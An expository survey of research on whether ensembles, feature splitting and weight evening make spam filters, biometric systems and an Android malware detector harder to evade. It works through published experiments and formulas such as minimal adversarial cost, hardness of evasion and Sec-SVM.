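# Ensembles and Model Complexity as a Defence Against Classifier Evasion

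## The claim that complex classifiers are harder to evade

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of an input and returns a label. Spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors are classifiers with two labels, malicious and legitimate. People who profit from the wrong label alter their inputs until the classifier lets them through. Such an alteration is an evasion attack if it happens after training, when the classifier is already in use. (In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the examples from which the classifier learns.)

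One defence, first proposed in the mid-2000s, is to make the classifier more complex, usually by combining many classifiers into one. This is meant to force the attacker to learn more about the system and change more of the input. However, "complex" can mean several things, which do not all protect against the same attacker.

### Classifiers, evasion and ensembles

To build a spam filter, for example, a designer picks a set of features, which are measurable properties of an email. In simple filters, each feature records whether a particular word is present (1) or absent (0), so an email becomes a row of ones and zeros. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the words that are present, and marks the email as spam if the total is above a threshold. A learning algorithm sets the weights using emails that people have already labelled.

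Training of this kind assumes that future emails will resemble past ones. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) points out that classical design methods do not take an adversary into account, which can leave systems vulnerable. With a linear spam filter, for example, a spammer can misspell incriminating words or add innocent ones, and each change lowers the total. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, dates the first systematic studies of this trick to 2004 and 2005.

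An ensemble is a set of classifiers with a fixed rule for combining their outputs into one decision. Older papers call it a "multiple classifier system", and each member is a base classifier. The usual reason for building one is to improve predictive performance, not security, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines ensemble learning in terms of that goal. The members have to differ from one another because identical classifiers make the same mistakes. Bagging does this by training each base classifier on a random resample of the training examples. The random subspace method, also called feature bagging, trains each one on a random subset of the features, so one member may depend heavily on a word that another does not use.

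The designer can combine the members' outputs by averaging their scores, taking a majority vote, or applying a logical OR, which flags an input if any member flags it. The choice affects how many members an attacker must evade. Under a logical OR, the attacker must evade every member, but the system also raises every member's false alarms. Under majority voting, the attacker must evade most of them. Averaging sets no fixed number, because a large drop in a few members' scores can pull the average below the threshold. If the system raises an alarm only when all members agree, the attacker needs to evade just one.

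### Two forms of the claim

The most common form of the claim is that several classifiers are harder to evade than one. Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, built a network intrusion detector out of several models of normal traffic. An attacker would have to disguise malicious traffic so that it passed multiple models, which they called "intuitively harder than evading just one model". How much harder depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If they all rely on the same few features, a change that fools one will probably fool the rest, and adding more models will help little. Even models that make different mistakes on ordinary inputs may make the same mistake on an input designed to deceive them.

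Another version of the claim concerns features. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) use "complex learning" to mean defences that make a model harder to reverse engineer with a limited number of probes, which are test inputs an attacker submits to see the model's output. Some rely on features that are difficult to imitate. Others balance the weights across many features, so that the attacker has to discover and imitate more of them. Sethi and colleagues include ensembles in this category because combining members trained on different views of the data in effect averages their weights.

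An invented example shows why balanced weights could make a filter harder to evade. Suppose a spam email contains five suspicious words, the threshold is 5, and the spammer can only delete words. In one filter, one word has a weight of 6 and the other four have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 10. Deleting the heaviest word is enough to evade this filter, because it lowers the total to 4. In another filter, each word has a weight of 2. The total is again 10, but the spammer has to delete three words to get below the threshold. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this difference between the filters.

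If one word really is a much better sign of spam than the others, a filter with even weights will play it down and make more mistakes on email that nobody has tampered with. Sethi and colleagues also warn that a more complex model can overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of its training examples, so that it generalises poorly and becomes more exposed to poisoning.

At first, little evidence supported either form of the claim. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli complained that existing strategies for making classifiers harder to evade rested only on "qualitative and intuitive arguments". They went on to run some of the first measurements, on spam filters.

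### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the classifier completely. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that studying them tests a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, but rarely starts with no knowledge. As Biggio and Roli observe, anyone attacking a malware detector knows what the detector is for, and must have some idea of the kind of features it uses, or their changes to the malware would have no effect. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, prepare the attack on that, and hope it also fools the real target. This tendency of attacks to carry over from one model to another is called transferability.

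Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Sethi and colleagues use it to object to defences that confuse the attacker, for example by giving deliberately unreliable answers. The principle also applies to part of the case for complexity. A complex model that is safe only because outsiders cannot work out how it functions loses that protection when the design leaks or somebody builds a good enough imitation. But if every successful disguise requires many changes, even an attacker who knows everything about the model still has to make them.

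Attackers also differ in what they want. In a targeted attack, as the term applies here, the attacker starts from a particular malicious input and tries to get it accepted with as few changes as possible. In an indiscriminate attack any accepted input will do. (Usage varies: Biggio and Roli call an attack targeted if it aims at a specific set of inputs, for instance to harm a given user, and NIST if the attacker chooses which wrong label the input receives.)

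Sethi and colleagues show how much the attacker's goal matters with a model problem in which every feature is 1 for the legitimate training example and 0 for the malicious one. With 101 such features, a targeted attacker can evade a rule that checks a single feature by changing that feature, but must change 51 features to evade a majority vote over all 101. For an attacker who submits random combinations, the two rules are equally easy to evade, since half of all combinations pass under either one. The ensemble is therefore harder to evade only for an attacker who wants to preserve a particular starting point. Many attackers do. A spammer, for example, needs a message that sells something, which a random bag of words will not do even though it may get through the filter.

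### The minimal cost of evasion

Comparing defences against targeted attacks requires a measure of how much the attacker has to give up. Daniel Lowd, then at the University of Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research supplied one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, treat a classifier as a function c that returns 1 for inputs it labels malicious and 0 for the rest. A second function, a, gives the cost to the attacker of using an input x. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among all inputs that the classifier accepts:

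MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }

A spammer would ideally send the email that makes the best sales pitch, and any change to that email has a cost. Lowd and Meek write this cost as a sum over the features, a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|, where x* is the ideal email and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. Removing the product's name would presumably have a higher cost than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the number of words added or obscured. In the five-word example above, the minimal cost of evasion is then 1 for the filter with uneven weights and 3 for the filter with even ones. Later work on ensembles often uses an average of this minimal cost, called the hardness of evasion, which is the expected minimum number of features that must change before a malicious input passes.

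A low minimum helps attackers only if they can find a disguise that needs close to that little change. Lowd and Meek therefore asked how many queries a black-box attacker needs to find one, given one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole classifier. If a filter accepted exactly two emails, an attacker who had one could find the other, which needs less change, only by luck or an exhaustive search. But such a filter would be useless, and linear classifiers are much easier to evade. For linear classifiers with word-presence features, where every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

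Lowd and Meek then tried the method on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with the same set of almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker could change only words from a guessed list. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. More than half of the disguises took at most 17% more changes than the true minimum, and the worst took 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the label, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of emails.

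### Five meanings of "complex"

People mean different things when they call a classifier complex, and these differ in their effect on the minimal cost of evasion. Some can raise that minimum, while others only make it harder to find.

Having more members is the most literal sense in which an ensemble can be more complex, and perhaps the least informative. If the members are linear and the ensemble averages their scores, the result is still a linear classifier, however many members there are, and its weights are the average of theirs. Any protection the extra members offer must therefore come from how averaging changes the weights.

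**Reliance on more features.** This directly affects minimal cost, at least for targeted attacks. The Hotmail experiment offers some indirect support. The two filters had the same features and the same linear form, but the maximum entropy model had more weights of large magnitude, and Lowd and Meek attribute its evasion with fewer changes to this difference. A model can have many features but rely on very few of them, so the number of features alone is a poor measure of security.

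A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that receive one label from those that receive the other. The boundary is flat in a linear classifier but can bend in a nonlinear one. Biggio and Roli describe how the belief that bending makes a classifier harder to evade became popular. In 2013 the security researchers Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They suggested that the nonlinear transformation was mathematically hard to invert.

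Biggio and Roli say plainly that the hypothesis was wrong. The attack had worked against linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. A better attack can work without inverting anything by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere because it consists of the weights, but a nonlinear classifier's gradient varies from place to place, so the attacker recomputes it after each small step. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers used this method to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

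Some complex classifiers make evasion harder to compute because they have no useful gradient. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output stays constant and then jumps. Finding the smallest change that evades a large collection of trees may take a lot of computation, even for a white-box attacker. That change still exists, however, and the attacker may be satisfied with one that is nearly as small. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect a linear filter's verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Yet for the same filters, they could guarantee finding a disguise that requires at most twice the minimum change. Biggio and Roli mention that an attacker can also run a gradient attack on a smooth substitute and try the results on the trees.

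A complex classifier could be harder to evade in the sense that an attacker needs more queries to learn it. This sense is the closest to Sethi and colleagues' definition of complex learning, and it matters only to an attacker who has to learn the model by querying it. Against the Hotmail filters, the median attack with the dictionary list used 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, but a list of the 1,000 most common words reduced the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. Lowd and Meek had designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, without trying to save queries. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and a white-box attacker needs none.

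## Splitting a spam filter into several classifiers

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that runs several hundred tests on every email. Most of the tests look for one fixed sign of spam, such as a keyword. Nine of them report the output of a text classifier, which scores the wording of the message. A test "fires" when it finds what it is looking for. SpamAssassin is a linear classifier whose features are the tests, each with its own weight. (A few tests look for signs of legitimate email and lower the total.)

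In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) asked whether dividing the same tests among several smaller classifiers would make them harder to evade. This changes only how the filter combines the tests. The attacker in this study can switch off any test that fires and has white-box knowledge, so the defence does not rely on secrecy, unlike the randomised ensemble that Biggio and colleagues proposed a year earlier.

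### Deriving the hardness of evasion

Biggio and colleagues proposed comparing the two designs by their hardness of evasion, the expected minimum number of features an attacker must change to evade the filter. An email that the filter already misses needs no changes, so it counts as zero in the average.

They derived the hardness for a simplified filter with n features, all of which have a weight of 1. The filter flags an email if at least t features fire. If k features fire on a particular email, the attacker has to bring that number down to t − 1, so the minimum number of changes is

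m = k − t + 1 if k ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

To get the average, they assumed that each feature fires on a malicious email with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of features that fire then follows a binomial distribution, and the hardness of the single filter is

H(single) = Σ (k − t + 1) · C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n.

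In the ensemble, N members each receive n/N of the features, with no overlap. A member flags the email if at least s of its own features fire, and a logical OR combines the members, so the attacker has to silence every member that flags the email. Because no two members share a feature, a change that helps against one member does nothing against another, and the numbers of changes add up:

m = Σ max(0, kⱼ − s + 1), summed over the members j = 1 to N,

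where kⱼ is the number of features that fire in member j. All members have the same expected value under these assumptions, so the hardness of the ensemble is N times the hardness of one member:

H(OR) = N · Σ (k − s + 1) · C(n/N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿᐟᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = s to n/N.

If the classifiers shared features, one change could let a message evade several of them, so adding up the changes needed to evade each one could overstate the attacker's work.

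If a filter has twelve rules and flags emails on which at least five fire, an attacker whose spam email triggers six needs 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 changes to evade it. The same rules could instead be divided into three groups of four, with each group flagging an email when at least two of its rules fire. If two rules fire in each group, silencing a group takes 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 change. Under a logical OR, the attacker must silence all three groups, which takes three changes. Under a majority vote, the attacker needs to silence only two groups, which takes two changes, the same as for the undivided filter, so dividing the rules helps in this example only when the groups are combined with OR.

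Biggio and colleagues chose OR partly because adding up the scores of linear members would have produced another linear classifier. OR is also simple, it keeps the number of missed attacks low, and it is already used in Snort, an open-source network intrusion detector that raises an alarm if any one of its tests fires. Dividing the tests into groups would add nothing to a system like Snort, because the attacker already has to switch off every test that fires.

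### Holding the false positive rate fixed

The twelve-rule example leaves out legitimate email. Any filter becomes harder to evade if its designer accepts more false positives, which are legitimate emails that the filter flags. If each of the twelve rules also fires on one legitimate email in ten, independently of the others, the undivided filter flags about 0.4% of legitimate email and the majority vote flags 0.8%. The OR ensemble flags 15%, which no mail provider would tolerate.

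If flagging 15% of legitimate email were acceptable, the designer could lower the undivided filter's threshold from five rules to three. That filter would flag 11% of legitimate email, and the attacker would need four changes to evade it, one more than for the ensemble. The designer could instead raise the threshold of each group in the ensemble to three rules, which would reduce its false positives to about 1%. But the example spam email, which triggers two rules per group, would then get through unchanged. A comparison between a single filter and an ensemble is fair only if both flag about the same share of legitimate email.

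Biggio and colleagues compared a single filter with ensembles of two to five classifiers, using the thresholds that minimised FP + FN/C, where FP is the false positive rate, FN is the share of spam missed, and C is how many times worse a false positive is than a missed spam. They used 300 features, each present in 25% of malicious and 15% of legitimate emails, and tried C = 1, 2, 10 and 100. They reported that the single filter was always more accurate without an attack but easier to evade, and that adding classifiers made the ensemble less accurate and harder to evade.

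The formulas do not easily reproduce this result. For C = 1, the single filter's lowest-cost threshold is 60 features. A malicious email triggers 75 features on average, and the formula gives a hardness of about 16. For three members with 100 features each, the best threshold is 24. A malicious email triggers an average of 25 features in each member, so the attacker has few to remove, and the formula gives a hardness of about 8.7 for the whole ensemble. The ensemble also has more false positives, 3.5% against roughly 1%. The ranking is the same for C = 100. With equally informative features and equal weights, the formulas seem to favour the single filter once false positives count, as in the twelve-rule example. The case for splitting has to rest on the experiment, where features differed in both informativeness and weight.

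### The SpamAssassin experiment

Biggio and colleagues ran the experiment with SpamAssassin 3.2.5 and the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 75,419 real emails from April to July 2007, about two thirds of them spam. They kept the 549 features whose values varied across the corpus. They trained the text classifier on the first 10,000 emails to arrive and the linear classifiers on the next 10,000, then tested on the remaining 55,419.

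Biggio and colleagues used a linear support vector machine as the learning algorithm, which sets the feature weights to separate the two classes by as wide a margin as possible. The weights could be unequal. For the ensembles, they divided the features at random into equal-sized groups and used the text classifier itself as one of the members. They set every classifier to keep its false positive rate below 1%.

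| Classifier | Legitimate email flagged | Spam missed | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 features |
| Three members, OR | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 features |
| Ten members, OR | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 features |

The single filter and the three-member ensemble can be compared fairly because their false positive rates are almost identical. Splitting the filter into three classifiers more than doubled the hardness of evasion, but the ensemble missed about 16 more spam emails per thousand when nobody was attacking it.

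Going from three members to ten raised the hardness much less, by only 0.24 features, which is close to the standard deviation of the ten-member figure (0.22). False positives rose by more than half, so some of this small gain may come from the ten-member ensemble being a stricter filter. An attacker facing ten members under OR may not have to evade all ten, because a member with a tenth of the features will often have too little evidence to flag the original email.

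Splitting probably helped here, though it does not help in the model, because the single filter depended heavily on a few strong tests. Its hardness of 1.37 implies that, for more than half of the spam it caught, switching off one test was enough to evade it. Biggio and colleagues mention that the tests based on the text classifier separated spam from legitimate email much better than the others did. A learning algorithm tends to give such tests large weights. Ensemble members without access to them must learn to recognise spam from weaker signs, and under the OR rule the attacker has to evade those members too. If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on how unevenly the single filter's weight was spread. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment did not compare the learned weights or try a majority vote on the same members.

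It also suggests a remedy that keeps one linear classifier and evens out its weights, for example by averaging many classifiers trained with bagging or the random subspace method.

### A longer study of the same filter

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) tested splitting again in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* and added a second strategy. For the splitting experiment they used the same version of SpamAssassin and the same corpus, but trained the classifiers on random samples of 2,000 emails and repeated the procedure five times. One ensemble combined the text classifier with two linear classifiers, and another combined it with ten.

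Besides the average hardness, they measured how much spam got through when the attacker could switch off a limited number of features. With a limit of one feature, the single filter missed about 70% of spam, while the ensembles missed between about 35% and 45%. Unlike an average, these figures show that the ensembles roughly halved the amount of spam missed under the smallest possible attack, but that a single well-chosen change still let more than a third of spam through.

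The single filter was more accurate than the ensembles. Biggio and colleagues described the difference as slight, but the single filter did two to three times better on their combined measure of error, which counted a false positive a hundred times as much as a missed spam. The ensembles' hardness was at most about twice as high. Whether the extra hardness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often spammers attack the filter and how much the lost legitimate email matters.

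An OR ensemble makes every false positive that any of its members makes, so Biggio and colleagues trained the members with a penalty for false positives ten times as large as the single filter's. They also discarded any random division of the features that produced a false positive rate above 1% on the training emails. They suggested dividing features by kind, so that each member uses a different sort of evidence, but did not test this.

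The other strategy was to add new tests to an existing filter, which is how the maintainers of spam filters usually respond to new tricks. For this strategy, Biggio and colleagues used a framework from Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues that treats spam filtering as a game between classifier and adversary. The adversary gains something from each spam email that gets through, but changing an email has a cost, and the adversary leaves it unchanged if that cost exceeds the gain. Biggio and colleagues set the cost of a change equal to the reduction in the filter's score. The minimum cost of getting an email past the filter is therefore the difference between its total score and the threshold. Any new test that fires on the email raises the total score and so increases this cost.

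They simulated this with 619 tests from SpamAssassin 3.2.4, starting with 119 and adding 100 at a time. Each time, they let the attacker respond first with the strategy that had been best against the old tests, and then with the best strategy against the enlarged set. The attacker's gain from adapting tended to shrink as the number of tests grew, because more and more emails took too much effort to disguise. Old disguises worked badly against an updated filter, and once it had more than 319 tests, an attacker who relied on them did worse than one who sent the spam unaltered, because the changes took effort but no longer worked.

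This result is partly built into the experiment, because Biggio and colleagues left the threshold and the old weights in place, and adding positive scores under a fixed threshold makes any filter stricter. Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because their performance measure penalised a false positive ten times as heavily as a missed spam, and performance still generally improved as they added tests. The main exception was a drop between 419 and 519 tests in the case without an attack. The simulation added tests in alphabetical order because SpamAssassin's documentation did not record when its developers had introduced each one. Real updates respond to the latest tricks and might do better.

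Adding tests gives the filter new information, while splitting it does not. Although both strategies produce more classifiers, evidence that one works is therefore weak evidence that the other does.

### What one change costs

All the hardness figures assume that every feature has the same cost to change. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that this might not be true in practice, and explained that different costs would have made the model much more complex. Lowd and Meek's cost function allows different costs, but someone has to specify them.

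The assumption affects how much extra protection the rise from 1.37 to 3.01 represents. Suppose that evading the single filter means changing the text classifier's verdict, which could require rewriting much of the message, and that evading the ensemble means doing that and misspelling two keywords. The spammer then makes three times as many changes with barely more effort. If the extra changes were instead the difficult ones, the ensemble would offer much more protection than the count suggests.

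A single edit can also change several features. Deleting one sentence from an email might switch off a keyword test in one member and lower the text classifier's score in another. The formula for the OR ensemble adds up the changes across members because they have no features in common, but all the members take their features from the same email. Biggio and colleagues checked whether the tests tended to fire together on the emails in the corpus, and found correlations close to zero on average, with a maximum of about 0.33 among spam emails. Those correlations describe ordinary spam, and are little evidence of which tests a spammer could switch off together by rewriting it.

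For the same reason, hardness figures from filters with different features are not comparable. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli attacked linear filters that used individual words as features. On the TREC corpus, they had to change between 30 and 50 words per email before all the spam got through. This does not make those filters ten times as secure as a SpamAssassin ensemble with a hardness of about 3. A single SpamAssassin test can depend on many words, and hardness is an average, whereas 30 to 50 is the number of changes needed to get every spam email past the filter.

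### Biometric systems that fail with one fake

Before these studies, the intuitive case for ensembles in security often came from biometrics. A multimodal biometric system checks more than one trait, such as a face and a fingerprint, before it accepts a person's claimed identity. An impostor would supposedly have to fake all of them. Biggio and colleagues had cited this argument in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*. In a 2014 paper, they built on other researchers' experiments to test the argument and found that it did not hold.

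Biggio and colleagues simulated a system with one classifier for faces and one for fingerprints, each scoring how well the submitted trait matches the stored one. The system combines the two scores by computing how many times more likely they are to come from the genuine user than from an impostor, and accepts the person if this ratio is above a threshold. The scores came from a public NIST data set covering 517 people. To imitate a perfect fake, they replaced the impostor's score for one trait with a score that the genuine user had achieved, and left the other score unchanged.

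At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors who used no fakes. It accepted 10% of impostors who had a perfect fake of the face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect fake of the fingerprint. A very good fingerprint score usually outweighed a face that did not match. Against this attack, the combined system was no more secure than its individual classifiers.

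The result differs from the spam filter's because the system combined the scores differently. Under a logical OR, where either classifier can reject a person by itself, the impostor in this simulation would still have had to get past the face classifier. However, the system would also turn away genuine users whenever either trait gave a poor reading, much as a spam filter flags legitimate email. A likelihood ratio avoids many of those rejections by letting strong evidence from one trait compensate for weak evidence from the other, but this also helps an impostor who has faked one trait well.

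Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, likewise found that the rate of false acceptances rose dramatically when an impostor faked either the face or the fingerprint. They added that having more sensors and classifiers gives an intruder more points to attack. One possible response is to give easily faked traits less influence on the decision. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, a 2009 paper by Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, proposed two schemes that do this by taking into account how secure each trait is when combining the evidence.

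The figures of 10% and 70% assume that a fake matches as well as the real trait, but an actual rubber fingerprint may match less well. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) repeated the evaluation on data sets that included actual fakes. They found that faking one trait could still defeat the combined system, but that assuming a perfect fake sometimes overstated the danger.

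## Averaging classifiers to spread the weight over more features

Splitting SpamAssassin into several classifiers probably helped because the single filter depended on a few strong tests. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, treated this dependence as a general weakness of linear filters. A learning algorithm gives its largest weights to the features that best separate spam from legitimate email in the training examples. Spammers can often guess these features and remove most of the filter's evidence by changing only them. Kolcz and Teo therefore proposed spreading the weight as evenly as possible over the features, at some risk to accuracy on unmodified email.

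In a variant of the earlier five-word example, the email's score must fall by 4. If the words have weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, deleting the heaviest one is enough. If each word has a weight of 1.6, the total is still 8, but the spammer has to delete three words.

### How averaging evens out the weights

Kolcz and Teo's method is almost the same as the random subspace method, and the designer averages the members' weights. Members trained without the strongest word have to learn from weaker words, so those words get larger weights than they would in a single filter.

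Suppose one member uses all five words and learns the weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Another member lacks the heaviest word and gives each of the other four a weight of 2. The average weights are 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The total is still 8, but the spammer now needs three deletions to lower the score by 4.

In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether ordinary bagging and random subspaces would have this effect, and extended the experiments in a longer journal article the same year. They had an intuitive reason to expect it from bagging too. Each random resample leaves out some training emails, so a word that looks very informative in the full training set may look less so in some resamples. They could not derive the size of either effect mathematically, so they measured both experimentally.

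Their measure of weight evenness, E, starts by sorting the n weights by absolute size, with the largest first. F(k) is the share of the total weight that belongs to the k heaviest features:

F(k) = (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

E = 2/(n − 1) · [n − Σ F(k)], summed from k = 1 to n.

E is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. For the weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the values of F are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. These add up to 3.75, so E is 2/4 × (5 − 3.75) = 0.625. For five weights of 1.6, the values of F add up to 3, so E is 2/4 × (5 − 3) = 1.

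### Bagging and random subspaces on two spam filters

Biggio and colleagues used the TREC 2007 emails again, with two kinds of filter. One was a text classifier with 20,000 words as features, trained on the first 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000. The other used the 549 SpamAssassin tests. For each filter they tried two linear learning algorithms, the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, which fits the weights so that the score gives the probability that an email is spam.

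The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. For random subspaces, each member received 30%, 50% or 80% of the features. For bagging, each member's resample was 30%, 50% or 100% of the size of the training set. The results are averages over five runs of every combination.

To score the filters, they varied the threshold and recorded the share of spam caught (TP) at each false positive rate (FP) up to 10%. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

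AUC10% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1.

The maximum score is 0.1, and a score of 0.08 means the filter catches 80% of spam on average over this range. Using the whole range avoids comparing a strict filter with a lenient one.

| Features | Algorithm | E, single classifier | E, bagging | E, random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | Logistic regression | 0.309 | 0.330–0.346 | 0.258–0.342 |
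| 20,000 words | SVM | 0.233 | 0.252–0.274 | 0.192–0.251 |
| 549 SpamAssassin tests | Logistic regression | 0.200 | 0.190–0.206 | 0.213–0.287 |
| 549 SpamAssassin tests | SVM | 0.147 | 0.126–0.162 | 0.177–0.434 |

Bagging made the text classifiers' weights more even in every configuration, and it made both classifiers harder for a white-box attacker to evade. It did not reduce accuracy. Without an attack, the single classifiers already scored 0.0994 and 0.0993, and the bagged ones scored slightly higher. Random subspaces helped the logistic regression text classifier a little, except with only five members, and did not help the SVM text classifier.

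The pattern was reversed with SpamAssassin, where random subspaces almost always made the filter harder to evade and bagging made little difference. Biggio and colleagues suggest that this is because only the nine tests based on SpamAssassin's text classifier are very informative. Bagging gives every member of the ensemble all nine, so every member is likely to depend on them. A random subspace can leave out most of the nine, and the member trained on it then has to rely on other tests.

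An ensemble of 20 SVMs, each using 30% of the tests, produced the largest increase in evenness, raising E from 0.147 to 0.434. Without an attack, it also lowered AUC10% from 0.0983 to 0.0968, which means the filter missed an average of 3.2% of spam instead of 1.7% across false positive rates up to 10%. Biggio and colleagues concluded that random subspaces improved SpamAssassin's accuracy as well as its robustness, but every random subspace ensemble they tested scored slightly below the single classifier when there was no attack.

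Evenness and robustness mostly rose together. The exception was the SVM text classifier, where the larger random subspace ensembles had slightly more even weights than the single classifier but were no harder to evade. One possible reason is that E depends on all the weights, whereas a white-box attacker cares mainly about the largest ones. In a filter where 20 words have a weight of 50 and the other 19,980 have a weight of 1, E is about 0.95, which looks almost perfectly even. But an attacker who can change the heavy words needs only 10 changes to lower an email's score by 500, compared with 477 if the same total weight were spread equally over all the words.

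### What the attacker knows about the weights

Biggio and colleagues also simulated spammers who did not know the weights. A white-box attacker changes the words with the largest weights first, removing suspicious words or adding innocent ones. For an attacker with partial knowledge, they swapped 10,000 randomly chosen pairs in the correct ranking of the 20,000 words. For an attacker who did not know which words mattered most, they shuffled the ranking completely.

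To lower AUC10% to 0.08, the white-box attacker had to change fewer than 20 words per email, the attacker with partial knowledge more than 60, and the attacker who picked words at random more than 400. These figures apply to both the single logistic regression classifier and its ensembles, so in this experiment the attacker's knowledge mattered far more than whether the filter was an ensemble.

Even weights also help less against an attacker who knows little, and can be a disadvantage. In the five-word example, a spammer who deletes three words at random always evades the filter if the weights are equal. If the weights are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the same spammer succeeds only 60% of the time, because the three deleted words have to include the heaviest one. The SpamAssassin results fit this explanation. SpamAssassin's default weights are much more even than the ones that Biggio and colleagues'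 algorithms learned. The default weights were much more robust than those of the single classifiers against a white-box attacker, but only about as robust against an attacker with partial knowledge, and less robust against random changes.

### The same protection from a single classifier

SpamAssassin's default weights are evidence that a filter can have even weights without being an ensemble. Its developers start from the weights of a single linear classifier and adjust them by hand, because they do not consider learned weights reliable enough. The adjusted weights had an evenness of 0.601, higher than that of any ensemble in the study. Without an attack, their AUC10% was 0.0974, a little below that of the single classifiers Biggio and colleagues trained, which had the advantage of training on emails from the same corpus. Against a white-box attacker, the random subspace ensembles matched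 or sometimes outperformed the hand-tuned weights, but only when the attacker made many changes.

The ensembles in this study also did not make the deployed filter more complex, because an average of linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier. Once the designer has averaged the weights, the separate classifiers can be discarded, and the filter takes no more computation than a single classifier. In principle, it is no harder to reverse engineer either, because Lowd and Meek's guarantee for attacks on linear filters also applies to an average of 20 linear classifiers. The study therefore supports spreading the weight over more features, but is weak evidence that complexity itself is a defence.

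A designer can also build robustness into the training of a single classifier. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis had already proposed an algorithm to avoid putting too much weight on any one feature. They described training as a game against an opponent who deletes features, and modified the SVM to withstand the most damaging deletions. They objected that simply spreading the weight evenly is not adapted to the particular classification task.

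### Limiting the weights of an Android malware detector

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, compared an averaged ensemble with a single classifier designed to have even weights. They worked with Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a request for permission to send text messages, a call to a sensitive system function, or a network address. Drebin finds more than a million such features, and Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 most informative.

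Their method starts from a limit on how much one change can achieve. Let f(x) be the score of a malicious app and f(x′) its score after the attacker has changed K features. The attacker can do no better than to change the K features with the largest weights, so

(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ max |wⱼ|.

The average reduction per change cannot exceed the largest weight, so an attacker who has to lower the score by s needs at least s / max |wⱼ| changes. In the five-word example, this minimum is 4/4 = 1 change for the uneven filter and 4/1.6 = 2.5, rounded up to three, for the even one.

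Demontis and colleagues therefore added a lower limit l and an upper limit u to the usual training problem of an SVM. Their version, which they called Sec-SVM, finds the weights that minimise

½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), subject to l ≤ wₖ ≤ u for every feature k,

where yᵢ is +1 if training app i is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The first sum keeps the weights small, the second penalises apps that the classifier gets wrong or only just gets right, and C sets the balance between them. Limiting the weights is useful only because the second sum is still there. Halving every weight along with the threshold would halve the largest weight without protecting anything, since the scores would shrink as well. But here the classifier must still separate the training apps by the same margin, so the features below the limit have to do more of the work.

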